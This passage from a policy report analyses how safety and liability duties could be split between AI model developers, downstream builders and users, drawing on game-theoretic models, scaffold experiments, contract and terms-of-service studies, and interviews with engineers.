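| Floor of 1.1 on the developer | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| Floors of 1.1 on the developer and 2.2 on the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

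If the specialist must meet a safety floor of 1.8, the developer invests nothing and earns more, while the specialist does all the safety work and loses most of its profit. Raising the floor to 2.2 does improve safety, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing.

The example fixes the revenue share, but in the full game the firms bargain over it after they learn the rule. Laufer and colleagues found that the rule can backfire under several standard theories of bargaining. They also proved that for any fixed share that gives both firms some revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety.

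### Duties on both firms

The last row of the table supports binding both firms. Final safety rises to 2.2, and each firm earns 2 × 2.2 − 1.1² = 3.19, more than it earned without any rules.

Regulation can raise profits here because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both stop too early. If they merely promised each other to do more, the specialist would have an incentive to break its promise. Once the developer had reached 1.1, the specialist would earn 3.20 by adding 1, but 3.19 by adding the promised 1.1. The developer would then earn 2.99, slightly less than without the deal. The two floors make both promises binding. The firms would gain from raising the floors up to 2 and 4, where each would earn 4. Stricter rules beyond that point would reduce their combined profit.

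*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an alternative game-theoretic model in which weak rules do not backfire. One provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money, and both the firms and the provider can reduce the risk by collecting more safety data. In this model, requiring a minimum safety level from either the provider or the firms raises safety.

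Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modeling competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms agree on the revenue share before the developer starts work, so a developer that skimps on safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's, the provider invests before negotiating its fee, so it can earn less if its model is less safe.

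Both games are theoretical, so it is uncertain whether a weak rule on builders would backfire in practice. But Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its safety work. Competition, by contrast, generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. Both games therefore give a reason to include the developer. Tsoy's game covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Tsoy also warns that strict rules cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

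The best objection to placing duties on everyone is that each firm may then blame the others. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on AI accountability, describes how sharing responsibility among teams in one organisation can dilute it until nobody is answerable, and finds similar gaps between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. If records are poor, an injured person may be unable to find out where the failure occurred or which firm could repair it.

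This objection is much stronger against a shared duty than against two separate ones. In the game, the developer must reach 1.1 and the specialist 2.2, and a regulator can check each figure. A law requiring both firms to cooperate on safety would give neither a specific standard to meet. The EU's mixed scheme separates model duties from system duties, but it relies heavily on firms sharing information with each other. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such disclosure does not adequately address fragmented responsibility when several firms contribute to an agent.

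### When a scaffold undoes the developer's work

Laufer and colleagues assume that safety is a single number, that the specialist can only add to what the developer achieved, and that firms that stay in the market always obey the rules. The scaffold experiments cast doubt on all three assumptions.

Of the game's assumptions, the one that fails most directly is that safety adds up, so that β₁ can never be lower than β₀. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, which dropped the answer options, made Claude Opus 4.6 behave less safely than it did on its own.

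A small change to the game shows why this matters. Let only a share s of the developer's work survive in the finished product, so that final safety is sβ₀ plus whatever the specialist adds. The developer now earns less from each unit of work, and its best choice falls to

β₀ = sδr/2c₀

If only half of the developer's safety work survives in the product, the developer in the example stops at 0.5 instead of 1. Half of that, 0.25, reaches the product and the specialist still adds 1, so final safety is 1.25 instead of 2. A floor of 1.1 on the developer would raise final safety only to 1.55. The range of specialist floors that backfire also shrinks, to between 1.125 and 1.25, because a weak rule has less work by the developer to discourage.

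In this version, the most useful duty may be to preserve the developer's work. Restoring the answer options recovered nearly all of Opus's loss, but in a finished product only the scaffold's author can do this. If builders had to make such repairs and developers could count on it, final safety in the example would return to 2 without a floor on anyone's total. Tsoy's game would need a similar change, since it also adds the provider's safety data to the downstream firm's.

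Treating safety as one number creates a different problem, because a developer could meet a required minimum average while one kind of harm got worse. The same scaffold lowered truthfulness scores but raised scores for answering and refusing correctly, so whether it made the models safer overall depends on the weight given to each. Laufer and colleagues' larger version of the game adds the technology's performance as a second quantity but still treats safety as a single number.

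Perfect compliance is also unlikely, and partial compliance can make the effects of a weak rule worse. Suppose the specialist is equally likely to obey the floor of 1.8 or to ignore it and do what earns it most. Leaving aside any penalty, the developer does best by cutting its work from 1 to 0.5, for an average payoff of 3.05 instead of 3. Final safety is then 1.8 if the specialist obeys and 1.5 if it doesn't, both lower than with no rule. Scaffolds also make compliance harder to check, because the bare model can keep scoring well on a developer's test while the finished product gets worse.

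### Duties that follow control

Reed and colleagues argue that placing all the responsibility on one party makes that party liable for things it could not have known about or controlled. They would allocate responsibility according to what each firm contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. In a regulated industry, the firm using the AI, such as a bank, would remain primarily responsible, but developers and integrators would also be responsible for the risks they shape.

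Under this approach, each company's duties would depend on how users reach the model. A company that runs its own chatbot would be responsible for every layer, including overnight changes to the system prompt. When a toymaker reaches the same model through an API, the toymaker would be responsible for the toy's instructions and age range, the developer would be responsible for the weights, and the host would have to monitor its service for misuse. If the toymaker downloads the weights instead, the developer cannot see the conversations, so the duty to monitor would pass to whoever runs the copy.

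*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists questions that a workable scheme for agents would need to settle, including when duties to monitor, intervene, compensate and repair should pass from one party to another, who can suspend an agent's approval, and when a change, such as connecting a new tool, calls for fresh certification. The paper presents these as research problems, not as rules that a legislature could copy.

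*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the program that coordinates an agent, and so in practice its builder, the "ultimate responsibility" for protecting the user from harm and for resolving problems involving third parties. It also gives the user the "final responsibility" for having used the whole chain of services. If the furniture shop's customer runs an agent that sends the shop a threatening letter, both the builder and the customer would be responsible under this scheme, and a court would still have to choose between them.

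A more serious objection is that firms can choose how much they control and know. A developer could publish its model's weights partly to escape the duty to monitor how the model is used. An API seller could avoid asking what its customers are building. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar incentive for developers to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If a developer discovers that its model can help with hacking and has no way to prevent it, releasing the model means admitting that it knew.

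A legislature could reduce this incentive by taking into account, when it assigns duties, how much control a firm had when it made its choice and what it would have learned by taking reasonable care. Before release, a developer decides whether to publish the weights and which safeguards to train into them. A developer that published the weights would then have heavier duties before release and lighter ones afterwards.

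Firms would still be less certain of their duties under this approach than under a size threshold. A small builder might need a lawyer to learn which duties it gained by fine-tuning a model or switching hosts, and the answer could change with its next product update.

### Contracts in place of law

Firms could instead divide the duties themselves. A developer and a builder know more about their product than a legislature does, and they can revise a contract whenever the access mode changes. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an enforceable contract to reach 1.1 and 2.2 would have the same effect as the two floors. Such a contract would work only if both firms could negotiate terms and check each other's work.

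Published terms of service differ greatly from these proposals. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. Providers typically give users the rights to the code and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, requires users to defend it against claims that arise from unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

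Treude found that these documents treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's own. That is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but much less reasonable when an agent makes dozens of changes while she is away. A contract can also encourage care. OpenAI offers some business customers protection against legal claims over the model's output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

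Ordinary users are in a weaker position than programmers. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. Two people coded each service's terms separately, then resolved their disagreements. All six services made users solely responsible for both their inputs and the model's outputs, and none explained how users could control those outputs. All except Google's also prohibited jailbreaking and reverse engineering, two of the few ways outsiders can investigate the model.

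These terms give the duty to the person with the least control over the weights, filters and system prompt. They can also keep information from regulators. According to Pandit and colleagues, Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Pandit and colleagues argue that such imbalances may make the terms unfair under EU consumer law, in which case courts could refuse to enforce them. Their study and Treude's both cover published documents, and a large company may negotiate better terms.

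Some documents do not assign responsibility. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers access to advanced models or computing power. Public terms left liability unstated in five programmes under one coding and seven under another, depending on whether a duty to administer accounts counted as liability.

Even a carefully negotiated contract binds only the firms that signed it, so a rejected job applicant or a child hurt by a toy would still need a legal claim that does not depend on the contract.

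### Engineers and the limits of their component

Whichever firm has a duty, its employees have to carry it out. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about harms their work might cause. Most software engineers work on modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. Widder and Nafus found that many interviewees divided responsibility in a similar way, acknowledging possible harms but thinking that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with them.

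One compared his work to making machines that make pipes, which a customer might turn into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another had built translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it, and he held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible for biased translations. A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence customers was closer to the users, but programme managers dealt with them, and he was glad of the separation.

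The engineers cared about how their work was used. One team disliked a request to track garment workers' movements and gave it such low priority that the client left. Some companies had vetted customers or cancelled contracts. But these efforts depended on personal contact with clients, which engineers expected to lose as their companies grew. One said he knew his current clients but would struggle to keep track of 10,000.

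The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are today. But they suggest why a general duty on "the supply chain" could achieve little. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so he treated it as outside his job. If a law required the maker of a translation component to test it for bias before release, the company would have to give someone time to run the test, and the engineer could no longer assume the client would do it.
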